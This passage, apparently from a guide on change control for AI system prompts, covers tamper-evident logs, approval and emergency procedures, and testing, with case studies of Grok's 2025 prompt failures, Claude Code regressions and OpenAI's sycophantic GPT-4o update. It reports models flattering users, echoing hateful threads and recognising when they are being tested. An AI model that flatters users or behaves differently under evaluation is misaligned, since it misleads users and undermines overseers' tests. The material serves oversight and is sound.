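After an accident, someone may be tempted to edit an old prediction to make it look better. Append-only storage makes this harder, because staff can add entries but cannot alter or delete them. They record a correction as a new entry that refers to the old one, as with the outcome in the example.

Administrators may still be able to get around the storage rules, so the log can also chain its entries together with hashes. Each entry's hash covers both its own content and the hash of the entry before it:

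hash of entry *n* = H(content of entry *n*, hash of entry *n* − 1)

Suppose entry 41 records a prediction of 20 extra harmful questions, and someone changes the 20 to 30 after the review. The hash of entry 41 no longer matches its content. If they recalculate that hash, it no longer fits the hash of entry 42, and so on to the end of the log. Anyone can find the break by recalculating the chain from the start.

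A person who controls the whole log can alter an entry and recalculate every later hash so the chain still looks valid, or delete the last few entries. The remedy is to regularly send the latest hash to someone outside that person's control, such as an auditor. A rewritten chain will not match the auditor's copy. If the operator sends a hash every day, an insider has less than a day to alter a new entry undetected.

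A false reason entered on the first day will pass every check, so someone still has to read the entries and judge whether they are true.

### What it takes to rerun an old configuration

Restoring the old prompt and threshold is usually enough to roll back a change, but finding out why a particular answer went wrong takes more information. The investigator needs the exact version of the main model, the filter's weights, the tool definitions, and the sampling settings, which control how randomly the model picks its words. They also need what the model read at the time: earlier messages, stored memories, search results, and details that software inserted into the prompt, such as the date. The search results need to be saved when the model reads them because the same search may return different pages six months later.

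Even with all of this, a single rerun may give a different answer, so it is better to run the question many times on each configuration and compare how often the fault appears. If the supplier has withdrawn the model, the operator cannot rerun it and has only the logged answers. Operators should therefore run a fixed set of test questions on every configuration while the model is still available, and keep the answers.

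Privacy limits how much an operator can keep. The configuration usually contains nothing personal, so the operator can store it for years. But a health assistant's conversations may mention a pregnancy or an overdose, so the operator should store them separately and delete them much sooner, subject to any legal retention periods. The answer log can keep the version, time and score after the conversation is deleted, and the fixed test set can use invented questions or ones that users have agreed to share.

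To allow deletion without altering the log, operators usually store each conversation elsewhere and put only a hash of it in the log. Before calculating the hash, the software adds a random string to the text, because otherwise someone could guess a short question and check the guess against the hash. When the operator deletes the conversation and its random string, the log stays intact and nobody can learn anything useful from the remaining hash.

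ETSI requires operators to securely delete "applicable data and configuration details" when they retire a system, but a later investigation may need them. Operators should decide in advance which configuration files to keep as records and for how long.

### Whether compulsory reasons turn into boilerplate

The main objection to requiring reasons is that people may type anything in the box so they can get on with their work. Hospitals provide plenty of evidence for this. When a doctor orders a drug that may react badly with another, the hospital's software shows a warning. The doctor can usually override it, and many systems then prompt for a reason.

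*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.2 million overrides of medication alerts at two Saudi hospitals where doctors had to choose a reason from a menu. They chose "no overridden reason selected" for 38% of overrides and "physician approved override", which only restates that a physician overrode the alert, for another 43%. Fewer than 0.5% of overrides had free text, and 68% of those entries were nonsense such as "Gjgfh".

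Even with better menus, people may not do what they promise in a reason field. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) checked patients' records after doctors in primary care practices near Boston had overridden warnings. In 121 justified overrides, the doctor had promised to "monitor as recommended", but only 43 of those patients got the monitoring. The researchers had sampled the 62 prescribers who overrode most often, so the average doctor may do better. If the reason for an AI override includes "we will watch for harmful answers", the record should turn that into a task with a person's name and a date.

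The hospital evidence is a weaker argument against change records than it seems, because much of the boilerplate came from systems that interrupted people too often. The Saudi doctors overrode more than 4,000 alerts a day, many of them repetitive. An operator that makes 30 changes a year can spend half an hour writing up each one. The doctors' decisions were also better than their explanations. Pharmacists assessed 307 of the overridden alerts and judged 79% of the overrides appropriate.

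Requiring a reason can also change what people do, as Goodwin found with forecasters. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, a systematic review, covers two American studies in which software prompted doctors to justify antibiotic prescriptions. The pilot found no significant effect, though its estimate was too imprecise to rule one out. The larger trial cut inappropriate prescribing by 7 percentage points relative to the comparison group. Much of the benefit depended on keeping the prompts in place. In the year after they stopped, the inappropriate prescribing rate among these doctors rose from 6.1% to 10.2%, while in the control clinics it fell from 14% to 12%, according to USC Price School's *Findings indicate that low-cost interventions could continue to work*.

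Software developers also explain their changes more often when encouraged to. *Improving the Quality of Commit Messages in Students' Projects* (2023) found that over 80% of the notes students wrote in a standard programming tool gave no reason for the change. When the tool was modified to encourage reasons, 76% of the notes gave both what had changed and why. The students evidently knew how to explain a change but skipped doing so when they could. The professionals studied by Tafreshipour and colleagues may be similar, since only 62 of their 931 notes on prompt changes gave any detail about the prompt.

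#### Fixed codes and free text

A fixed list of reasons makes entries easy to count, but the counts are useful only if the options fit. In *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) compared ten American sites and found 177 different reasons, with some sites offering three and another offering 100. Half of the 177 had nothing to do with drug interactions, such as "patient is NOT pregnant", often because the site used one list for every kind of alert. Doctors chose irrelevant options almost 85,000 times, so some were clearly picking whichever option was easiest to select.

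Codes can work well when they describe a fact that someone can check. *Impact of mandatory indications for outpatient antibiotic orders* found that the condition a clinician had to select when prescribing an antibiotic matched the diagnosis in the patient's chart 95.2% of the time, compared with 87.7% for ordinary diagnosis codes over the same period. This shows that the entries were consistent with the charts, but not that the diagnoses were right. The match was worse for bronchitis, possibly because the menu added "antibiotics typically not indicated" to that option. Similarly, if an operator's menu includes "response to bad press", few people will probably choose it, even when it is the real reason.

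Free text is harder to count, but it can reveal problems that the designers of a list did not foresee. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* found that when a blood-pressure alert's menu had no option for disagreeing with its advice, doctors used the comment box to do so. In an earlier collection of 68 faulty hospital alerts, staff had discovered five by reading such comments. Healthcare IT News' *How 'cranky comments' can help spot CDS alert errors* reports that this happened by chance, while a student researcher was looking through overrides. In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, Wright and colleagues recommend reading all such comments regularly.

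People also put sensitive information in free text. Wright and colleagues did not collect free text from their ten sites, partly because earlier work had found patients' health information and sometimes even passwords in it. A change record should therefore refer to a user's conversation by its log number and never include the conversation itself.

An operator can record the reason for each override with both a code and free text. Perhaps seven codes would cover most overrides: new law or policy, traced fault, reported harm, too many harmless requests blocked, cost or speed, user preference, and other. Two or three sentences of free text then give the particulars. The approver should send back a reason like "Improve the user experience", because it could justify any change. A reason like "177 of the 180 blocked questions we reviewed in this range were harmless" is specific to one change,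 and a colleague can check it by counting the questions again.

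## Who approves a change, and what to do in an emergency

An approver can stop a bad change only if the change needs their approval to go live. IT departments have long had rules for this, and most of those rules suit AI overrides. Deciding how much approval to require is harder, because every extra signature delays good changes as well as bad ones.

### Standard, normal and emergency changes

Many IT departments follow ITIL, a body of guidance on running computer services. ITIL defines a change as adding, modifying or removing "anything that could have a direct or indirect effect on services" (AWS, *Change enablement in ITIL®4*). Even a one-word edit to a system prompt is a change under this definition.

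*Change Enablement*, Metro State University's guide for its own staff, describes ITIL's three classes of change. A *standard change* is routine and low-risk, and follows a documented procedure. Once someone has authorised the procedure, staff can use it without a new assessment each time. A *normal change* needs permission from a designated person or group, and an assessment in proportion to its risk. An *emergency change* resolves a major incident or closes a serious security hole. Staff assess and authorise it faster than usual, and complete the documentation and a full review afterwards.

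UNC's *ITS Unit Standard on IT Change Management*, a policy for the university's IT staff, allows approval of a change by consensus, by a designated authority, or in advance through a template for that type of change. It also lets the chief information officer grant exceptions, but only in writing.

The three classes mix risk with urgency. Standard and normal changes differ in risk, while an emergency change differs in urgency, and a prompt edit at midnight can be both urgent and risky. The choice of reviewer should therefore depend on risk, and urgency should affect only whether the review happens before or after release.

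### Two people and a lock

*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* is a catalogue of safeguards for computer systems published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under its guidance, an organisation should decide which kinds of change to control, analyse their effects on security and privacy beforehand, approve or reject each one, and keep the records. Only "qualified and authorized individuals" should make changes.

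The catalogue's optional additions are stricter. In one, software blocks every change until the designated people have approved it. Another, dual authorisation, requires two qualified people to approve and carry out a change, and NIST suggests rotating the pair to reduce the risk of collusion. In a third, the system responds automatically to unauthorised changes, for example by alerting staff or halting some functions.

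NIST recommends different sets of safeguards for low, moderate and high-impact systems. CSF Tools' *CM-3*, a reference page on change control, lists testing before release for moderate and high-impact systems, but blocking unapproved changes only for high-impact ones. No set includes an automatic response to unauthorised changes, so an organisation that wants one has to add it.

Having different people write and approve a change helps even when everyone is honest, because a colleague is less likely to share the author's confidence in the fix. But a written policy requiring a second person works only if people remember and obey it, while technical enforcement also works when someone is tired, hurried or sure they are right.

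Enforcement can be fairly simple for a system prompt. The operator keeps the prompt in a shared store and lets only the deployment tool write to the live system. The tool rejects any version that lacks approval from someone other than its author. These controls have to apply to senior staff and cover every way text can reach the model, including administrators' consoles and code that assembles the prompt from pieces.

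### Three failures at xAI in 2025

Three failures of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, show what happens when different controls are missing.

#### February: an instruction to ignore sources

In February 2025, users noticed that Grok's system prompt included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) cites co-founder Igor Babuschkin, who said an employee had made the change, believing it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". xAI removed the line after users pointed it out, and Babuschkin said Musk had not been involved.

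According to eWeek, Babuschkin also said that code reviewers had missed the change and that the employee had been reacting to negative posts on X. The reviewers' involvement complicates the story of one person acting alone, but both accounts can be true if the reviewers checked the edit for technical mistakes and nobody was required to ask whether Grok should ignore those sources. VentureBeat reported that Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, publicly asked whether people could change the prompt without review.

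The missing control was approval by someone responsible for what Grok tells people about politics. A log alone would have shown who added the line and when, which would have helped xAI investigate the change but not prevent it. Babuschkin argued that the system was working as it should because users could read the prompt. Users did catch this line, but only after it was live, and its wording was unusually blatant.

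#### May: an edit that got round code review

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Engadget's examples include questions about a baseball player's salary and how often HBO had renamed its streaming service. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced in full, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt, made at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI said someone had "circumvented" its code review but did not name the person or explain how they did it.

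This time a review process existed, but no control stopped employees from bypassing it. xAI promised further checks so that employees "can't modify the prompt without review", and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It also began publishing its prompts.

An automatic log would have recorded which account made the edit. A log that employees filled in themselves would not have helped, because a person who avoids review is unlikely to write an entry. Software that compared the live prompt with the approved one every minute could also have raised an alarm or restored the approved text by 3:20.

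#### July: old instructions that came back

On 8 July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company had updated code "upstream" of the Grok bot at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The update unexpectedly brought back a set of old instructions and ran for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

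To find the cause, xAI's staff used ablations, removing one part at a time to see its effect, and blamed three instructions. One told Grok not to be "afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. In a hateful thread, Grok followed these instructions by joining in.

Outsiders can check only parts of this account. Lucas Hansen of the AI nonprofit CivAI said that xAI changed Grok's system prompt on Monday 7 July, according to Fortune (2025). The date matches xAI's account, but xAI described a code update, so Hansen may have been describing a separate change. The programmer Simon Willison found that the line about political correctness did not appear in the history of xAI's published prompts. Either the line came from code outside the published files, as xAI's account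 implies, or the files were incomplete. On 9 July, Musk had focused instead on Grok being "too compliant to user prompts". The two explanations are compatible, since the old instructions told Grok to match the user's tone.

If xAI's account is right, the missing control was a test of the complete prompt after the code update. Requiring approval for the update might not have helped, because a reviewer reading the changed code might never have seen the old instructions it would bring back. A log of prompt edits would have been empty, since nobody deliberately edited the prompt. But a log of the full text that reached the model would have shown new lines at 11 p.m., giving staff a short list of possible causes before they ran any experiments.

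xAI was also slow to act. It first noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July, and 16 hours after 11 p.m. is 3 p.m., so the bot kept running for about three hours or more after staff knew of the problem. Someone on duty needed the authority to turn it off.

### How much approval is worth having

After failures like these, a company may want a committee to approve every change. Many IT departments have one, called a change advisory board. The best-known research on these boards is in *Accelerate*, a 2018 book by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim about how companies develop and release software. Teams that needed outside approval released changes more slowly and less often, and took longer to recover from failures. Their changes failed just as often as other teams' did. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes the book's conclusion that such approval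 is "worse than having no change approval process at all".

The evidence doesn't fully support the verdict. The book relied on data from 2014 to 2017, according to Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*, and it reported correlations. Octopus Deploy, which sells deployment software and criticizes these boards, notes that some companies set one up after a series of failures. If companies with fragile systems are more likely to have boards, the boards could prevent some failures and still show no correlation with the failure rate.

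DORA, the research programme behind the book, found in 2019 that formal outside review was not associated with fewer failed changes. It also found support for the explanation that such review can do harm because slow approval leads teams to save up their changes and release many at once, which makes each release more likely to break something. DORA recommends review by a colleague during development, backed by automated tests and monitoring, and keeping the board for decisions that involve a business trade-off and for helping teams coordinate.

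King's *Major tech changes more likely to cause incidents* reports that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British regulator, studied more than a million changes made in 2019 by a sample of financial firms, including banks and insurers. The firms' review boards approved over 90% of the major changes they saw, and HSF Kramer (2021) notes that some boards had not rejected any. High approval rates could mean that staff fix or drop weak proposals before the boards see them. But according to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change*, the FCA suspected that the boards were acting more as "flight control", scheduling changes more than judging them.

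But the FCA also found that firms with strong governance and risk management made more successful changes. Forrester's *The New Change Management* similarly reports, from the company's own study, that effective change management was strongly correlated with systems staying available, but sending every change to a board was not correlated with better availability or fewer failures. These findings support careful review of risky changes and count against sending every change to a board.

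AI operators probably need more human review per change than DORA recommends for ordinary software. DORA's approach depends on tests and monitoring that catch a bad change quickly, and these work less well when the failure is a fluent but harmful answer. Operators also have time for more review. The firms in the FCA's sample averaged 35,000 changes a year, or nearly 100 a day, while an operator that makes 30 a year can spend an hour reviewing each one. The reviewer should still be one well-informed person who can answer the same day, because waiting for a committee that meets every two weeks would leave a harmful prompt in place until the next meeting.

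#### What approvers need to see

The person who approves a change can also be wrong. *Guiding supervisors in artificial intelligence-enabled forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Lee, 2025) describes two experiments in which an AI system forecast demand, a planner could accept or revise the forecast, and a supervisor, acting as approver, chose which version to use.

In the first experiment, the researchers told supervisors how likely planners' revisions were to improve a forecast overall. The supervisors were still too optimistic and also showed "mean anchoring", a pull towards the average. The second experiment split these odds by the direction and size of the revision. Wider gaps between the odds made no significant difference on their own, but when the gaps were wide, more detail led supervisors to use the guidance more.

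Choosing a forecast is simpler than judging a prompt, but the experiments suggest that an approver will learn little from hearing that half of the company's past changes helped. Success rates for each type of change would be more useful, for example that removing old instructions helped eight times out of ten and adding new ones only three. Most operators will need years to collect such figures. Until then, the approver can at least compare how the old and new configurations answer the same questions, so that keeping the old one is a real option. A form with only an "Approve" button makes the new version look like the default.

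### Sorting overrides by risk

An operator can sort proposed overrides by reach, reversibility and possible harm. *Reach* is the share of users or requests that the change will eventually affect. If it were only the share in the first trial, an author could start with 1% of users and widen the release without further approval. *Reversibility* covers how quickly the operator can restore the old configuration and whether anyone can undo what happened in the meantime. *Harm* is the worst plausible result if the change goes wrong.

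1. If the change fits a template that someone has already approved, it is a standard change. The template should specify which line or setting staff may alter and within what limits. A type of change should get a template only if any mistake would do little harm and staff could correct it within minutes.

2. If there is no template, it is a normal change and needs an approver other than the author. A colleague who knows the product is enough when the worst result is a worse answer for a limited group of users.

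3. A specialist or senior manager should approve a normal change if it could seriously hurt someone, if its effects may be impossible to undo, or if it would noticeably affect most users. Instructions about elections, public figures or the operator's owner belong here too, as the Grok cases show.

4. If waiting for approval would probably do more harm than acting now, it is also an emergency change. The same person reviews it as would have approved it otherwise, but does so after release.

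The table applies these rules to the fictional health assistant whose change record appeared earlier.

| Override | Reach | Reversibility | Harm if it goes wrong | Class and approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update a pharmacy's opening hours in the prompt | All users | Minutes | A wasted trip | Standard, through a template |
| Use lists instead of paragraphs in one small app | Few users | Minutes | Answers that are harder to read | Normal, a colleague |
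| Shorten the default thinking time | Most users | Minutes, but not for answers already given | Slightly worse answers for many people | Normal, a senior manager |
| Raise the medicine filter's threshold | Most users | Minutes, but not for answers already given | A dangerous dose | Normal, the clinical safety lead |
| Let the assistant send repeat-prescription requests | Few users at first | Impossible once a pharmacy has acted | The wrong medicine | Normal, the clinical safety lead |

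If the author and approver disagree about a change's class, they should use the stricter one. A company with a single employee can't separate the two roles, but it can ask an outside adviser to approve the riskiest changes, and it can wait a day before releasing the rest.

### An emergency change, step by step

Suppose that at 22:40 on a Saturday, a pharmacist reports that the health assistant has given an adult dose of a painkiller for a two-year-old. The engineer on call asks the same question ten times and gets the wrong dose three times. The quickest remedy would be to restore the previous configuration version, which many operators could treat as a standard change, but the engineer tries that version in a test environment and finds the same fault.

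The operator should decide in advance what the engineer may do without permission. Sensible choices are restoring an earlier version, turning off a feature, and tightening a filter. Loosening a filter or writing new instructions should need a second person's approval, even if only by phone, because new wording can cause new problems. Under this rule, OpenAI's late-night edit to make GPT-4o less flattering would have needed approval.

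At 22:50 the engineer blocks all questions about children's doses. A parent with a feverish child may still need an answer, so the assistant shows the number of a 24-hour medical advice line instead.

The deployment lock has to let an engineer make changes in an emergency. IT departments use "break-glass" access for this, named after alarms behind a glass panel. It lets an authorised person bypass the usual approval, but immediately alerts several colleagues and records everything that person does, so that misuse by an intruder or a careless employee would be noticed.

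The deployment tool immediately records the engineer's name, the time, and the configuration before and after. The engineer then adds what they saw, the log numbers of the conversations, and what they expect the block to do. This should take about two minutes. The rest of the change record can wait until the next day.

By 23:20 a second person, either the clinical safety lead or a deputy, should have confirmed or reversed the block. If neither answers, the tool should keep calling people further up a list. The block stays in place meanwhile.

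The clinical safety lead should finish the full review within 24 hours of the change, even on a Sunday. They check whether there really was an emergency, whether the block works, and whether it stops questions it should let through. Staff also run any tests the engineer skipped.

An emergency change should lapse after 72 hours (in this example, at 22:50 on Tuesday) unless the reviewer has approved it as a normal change with its own review and expiry dates. For most changes, the deployment tool can then restore the previous version. A protective block, like any protective filter that reaches its expiry date, should stay in place while the tool alerts a named director, who has to approve the block or order its removal.

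These deadlines are suggestions, and an operator whose system controls machinery would need shorter ones. Emergency changes do not necessarily cause more incidents than other changes. Pinsent Masons reports that 1.5% of emergency changes in the FCA's sample caused an incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes. The FCA suggested that firms may have been more alert to risk when making emergency changes.

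Staff can still use the emergency route to avoid review. An operator should count how often people use it and how often the reviewer later disagrees that the change was urgent. If staff regularly declare emergencies to release ordinary changes, the normal process is probably too slow. DORA recommends making that process fast and reliable enough to handle emergencies too.

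## Testing and releasing a system prompt change

In an emergency, staff edit the prompt first and test it afterwards, but most prompt changes can wait a few days. That leaves time to try the new prompt on test questions with every model that will receive it, let staff use it, and release it gradually. Anthropic did much of this testing for its coding tool Claude Code in early 2026 and still released three changes that made the tool worse.

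### Three changes to Claude Code

On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. At high effort, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's internal tests, medium effort was slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks. Users soon complained that the tool felt less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. The tests had detected the loss of quality, but a test set can't measure how much users will mind such a loss, and Anthropic misjudged that.

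The second change, on 26 March, was meant to save time and money. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the model has a record of why it made each edit. Anthropic decided to clear the old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less of this record, and users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool. The bug also stopped the system from reusing stored copies of the conversation, which Anthropic believes is why some people used up their allowances unusually fast.

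Human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, and use by Anthropic's staff all failed to catch this bug. It appeared only in sessions that someone had left idle, and an unrelated display change hid it in most command-line sessions. Engineers took more than a week to confirm the cause, and they fixed the bug on 10 April. Anthropic later reran its automated code review on the faulty change. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

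The third change was the pair of length limits in the system prompt, which Anthropic added on 16 April because the new Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm. Staff investigating the complaints found the 3% drop only when they ran ablations on the prompt with a broader set of evaluations. Both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 showed the drop, which makes it less likely to be a chance result from running many evaluations. Anthropic removed the limits on 20 April.

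Anthropic then promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. It built tools that make prompt changes easier to review, and told its developers to restrict model-specific changes to the model concerned. It will also add a waiting period and a gradual release for any change that might make the tool less capable, and more of its staff will use the exact version that the public uses. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an outside analysis of session files that reported symptoms similar to those in users' complaints.

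### Fixed test sets

A fixed test set, or golden set, pairs inputs with known good answers or with properties the answers must have. The operator stores it alongside the prompt and runs it after every edit. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, suggests 50 to 200 cases, chosen to cover the known kinds of failure. For the fictional health assistant, these might include a question about a child's dose, a request for a lethal dose, and every question the assistant has got badly wrong.

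Since the wording of answers varies, the tests should check whether an answer breaks a rule, for example by giving more than the maximum dose. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes running a test set automatically whenever the model or the prompt changes, and looking for new factual errors, weaker refusals and leaks of sensitive information.

The set also has to cover behaviour that the author did not mean to change. Commey tested two small open models on 30 cases each of extracting data in a strict format, answering questions from supplied documents with citations, and following instructions. Adding some generic rules to the prompt raised one model's passes on extraction from 4 to 22 but cut its passes on the document questions from 26 to 9. An operator who tested only extraction would have released the change.

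An overall score would have hidden the damage too, because the model's total fell only from 50 passes out of 90 to 48. *CASPER* (2026) builds on a proposal to track groups of related cases, called slices, because a single case is too erratic and an overall score too coarse. Commey's cases were synthetic and the models far smaller than those in commercial products, so the experiment shows that such trade-offs can happen but not how common they are.

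### How many tasks a comparison needs

A set of 200 cases will reveal a collapse like that one, but it will often miss a small decline. The standard formula for comparing two pass rates gives the number of tasks, *n*, that each version needs:

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two pass rates. Setting *z*₁ to 1.96 gives 5% significance, which means a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none. Setting *z*₂ to 0.84 gives 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. To tell a 70% pass rate from 67%:

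*n* = 2.80² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.67 × 0.33) / 0.03² = 7.84 × 0.4311 / 0.0009 ≈ 3,755

The operator therefore needs about 3,750 tasks for each version, or 7,500 runs in all. With 200 tasks per version, the test could reliably detect a fall from 70% only if it were about 13 points or more.

The formula assumes that each version gets its own random tasks. A paired comparison runs both versions on the same tasks and needs fewer of them, because some tasks are hard for both versions and some are easy for both. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives the variance of the average difference, which measures how much that difference would vary by chance:

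variance = (variance of old scores + variance of new scores − 2 × covariance) / *n*

The covariance is large when the two versions tend to pass and fail the same tasks. Unpaired tests have no covariance to subtract, so their results are noisier.

When results are pass or fail, only the tasks on which the two versions disagree provide evidence of a difference. Suppose the new prompt fails on 8% of all tasks where the old one passed, and passes on 5% where the old one failed. The pass rate still falls by three points, but the operator needs only 7.84 × (0.13 − 0.03²) / 0.03², or about 1,125 tasks, each run on both versions. The new prompt would then do worse on about 90 tasks and better on about 56. McNemar's test, the usual test for such data, divides the squared difference between these counts by their total, which gives (90 − 56)² / (90 + 56) ≈ 7.9. Any result above 3.84 is significant at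 the 5% level.

Test results also vary when nothing has changed. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran AI coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks. The best and worst runs of an identical setup differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and turning off random word choice did not remove the variation. At the typical level of noise, detecting a two-point change took about nine runs of each version, and a one-point change took 36. Jarmak found that one configuration led another by 0.054 in average score, but the lead shrank to 0.0035 when each had run three times.

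Repeating a task reduces the noise from the model's randomness, but only adding tasks can show whether the result holds beyond those in the set. Even so, sampling more answers per question cut the smallest detectable difference from 13.2% to 7.5% in a worked example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which Jarmak cites.

An operator can check its method for comparing prompts by comparing the old prompt with itself, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does with two samples from one model. If the method often finds a "difference", its margins of error are too narrow. The operator should also decide beforehand how large a loss it would accept, and release the new prompt only if the results rule out a larger one, because a test that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect it.

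These calculations show how noise can hide a small drop, but they don't explain why Anthropic missed one. Its account doesn't give the number of tasks or the pass rates, and staff found the drop after broadening the evaluations. If the original tests did not cover the behaviour that the length limits damaged, running them ten times as often would not have revealed the drop and would have made Anthropic more confident that there was none.

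### Removing lines one at a time

An ablation can show which line of a prompt causes a fault and which lines no longer have any effect. But it can mislead when the effect of one line depends on another. Suppose two lines both ask for short answers. The table gives invented pass rates for two possibilities.

| Lines in the prompt | If either line does all the harm | If the lines do harm only together |
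|---|---|---|
| Neither | 80% | 80% |
| First only | 74% | 80% |
| Second only | 74% | 80% |
| Both | 74% | 74% |

In the middle column, removing either line from the full prompt changes nothing, because the other line still causes the full six-point loss. An operator who removes one line at a time will conclude that both are harmless. In the right-hand column, each line looks safe when tested without the other, but removing either from the full prompt gains six points. An operator who adds up the gains from removing one line at a time will get a total harm of twelve points, when the real figure is six.

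The interaction is the score with both lines, minus the two scores with only one line, plus the score with neither. It is zero if the effects of the two lines add up. Here it is +6 points in the middle column and −6 in the right-hand one. An interaction may have contributed to Anthropic's problem, since the company reported that the length limits hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes".

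*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether instructions interact by giving five OpenAI models 164 programming problems under 27 combinations of instructions. With no extra instructions, GPT-4o-mini solved 73.8% of the problems. Three instructions each helped or made little difference alone: asking for output in JSON, a structured format; telling the model it was an expert; and stressing the task's importance. Adding up their separate effects predicted a score of 85.4% for all three together, but the model scored 73.2%.

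All eight combinations of three instructions scored below their predictions on that model. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because all eight predictions used the same baseline score, and a baseline that was low by chance would make every combination appear to fall short. The newer GPT-4.1 models showed no consistent shortfall, and current models may differ again.

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten lines give 1,024 possible prompts. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends a fractional factorial design, which tests a chosen subset. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) used one to test four parts of a system with 8 of the 16 possible combinations. This separated the effect of each part from the interactions between pairs, though such a small design can't always identify which pair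 is interacting. For a prompt, removing related lines as a group, such as every instruction about length, and testing a new line with and without them is often enough. The operator should also always test the complete prompt that users will get.

### Testing each model

Anthropic wrote the length limits with Opus 4.7 in mind, but the limits also applied to Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. An instruction that corrects one model's habit may not help another model, or may harm it. In Commey's experiment, generic rules ruined one model's answers to document questions but did no visible harm to the other model's answers. The second model's passes rose from 19 to 22 out of 30, which is a small enough change to be chance.

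*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual trial of the same prompts on several Claude models. Code for databases and logins stayed stable, but results for tasks involving structured data varied more, and one model wrote JavaScript when the prompt called for Python. So an operator should run the test set on every model that will receive the prompt, including any fallback model. Fallback models are easy to forget because they handle only the few requests that a filter has flagged as risky.

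### Staff use and testers' doubts

Staff who use the product for real work can notice faults that nobody thought to test for. They need the same version as the public, including the prompt and default settings, but many of Anthropic's staff were using a version for testing new features. Staff should also use the product as customers do, which for a coding tool includes leaving a session open over lunch and coming back to it.

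Somebody then has to act on what they notice. OpenAI faced this problem with its sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, and it can also arise with a prompt change. The update combined several adjustments, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each adjustment had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. Two lines in a prompt can interact in a similar way.

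OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and so did its A/B test on a small share of users. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mainly worried about its tone and style and did not specifically flag sycophancy. None of the tests that OpenAI used to approve launches measured sycophancy either. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable test results despite the testers' vague unease.

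That would have been a reasonable way to weigh the evidence if the numbers had measured what the testers were worried about. But users can give a flattering answer a thumbs-up, so the fault itself could have raised the ratings. OpenAI later acknowledged that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. When testers have a doubt that no existing measure covers, the operator should write a test for it before release. Even fifty conversations in which a user proposes a bad idea would have let OpenAI count how often the model flattered the user.

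After the episode, OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, block a launch even when A/B test results look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a newer step, in which OpenAI takes recent conversations from users who allow it, removes identifying details and deletes the old model's last answer. The new model writes a replacement, and automated checks look for bad behaviour. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, the company recorded predictions of how often 20 kinds of bad behaviour would occur. Across several GPT-5 models and about 1.3 million conversations, the typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5, though the worst errors were much larger.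 For a true rate of 10 in 100,000, a factor of 1.5 means OpenAI might have predicted 15 or about 7.

Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to detect that it is being tested. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, about the same as for real traffic (5.4%), but it recognised conventional tests almost every time. The method can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and old conversations don't show how users will react to the new model. OpenAI developed the method for new models, but an operator could also use it to make a paired comparison of an old and a new prompt by replaying the same conversations with each.

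### Gradual release and the waiting period

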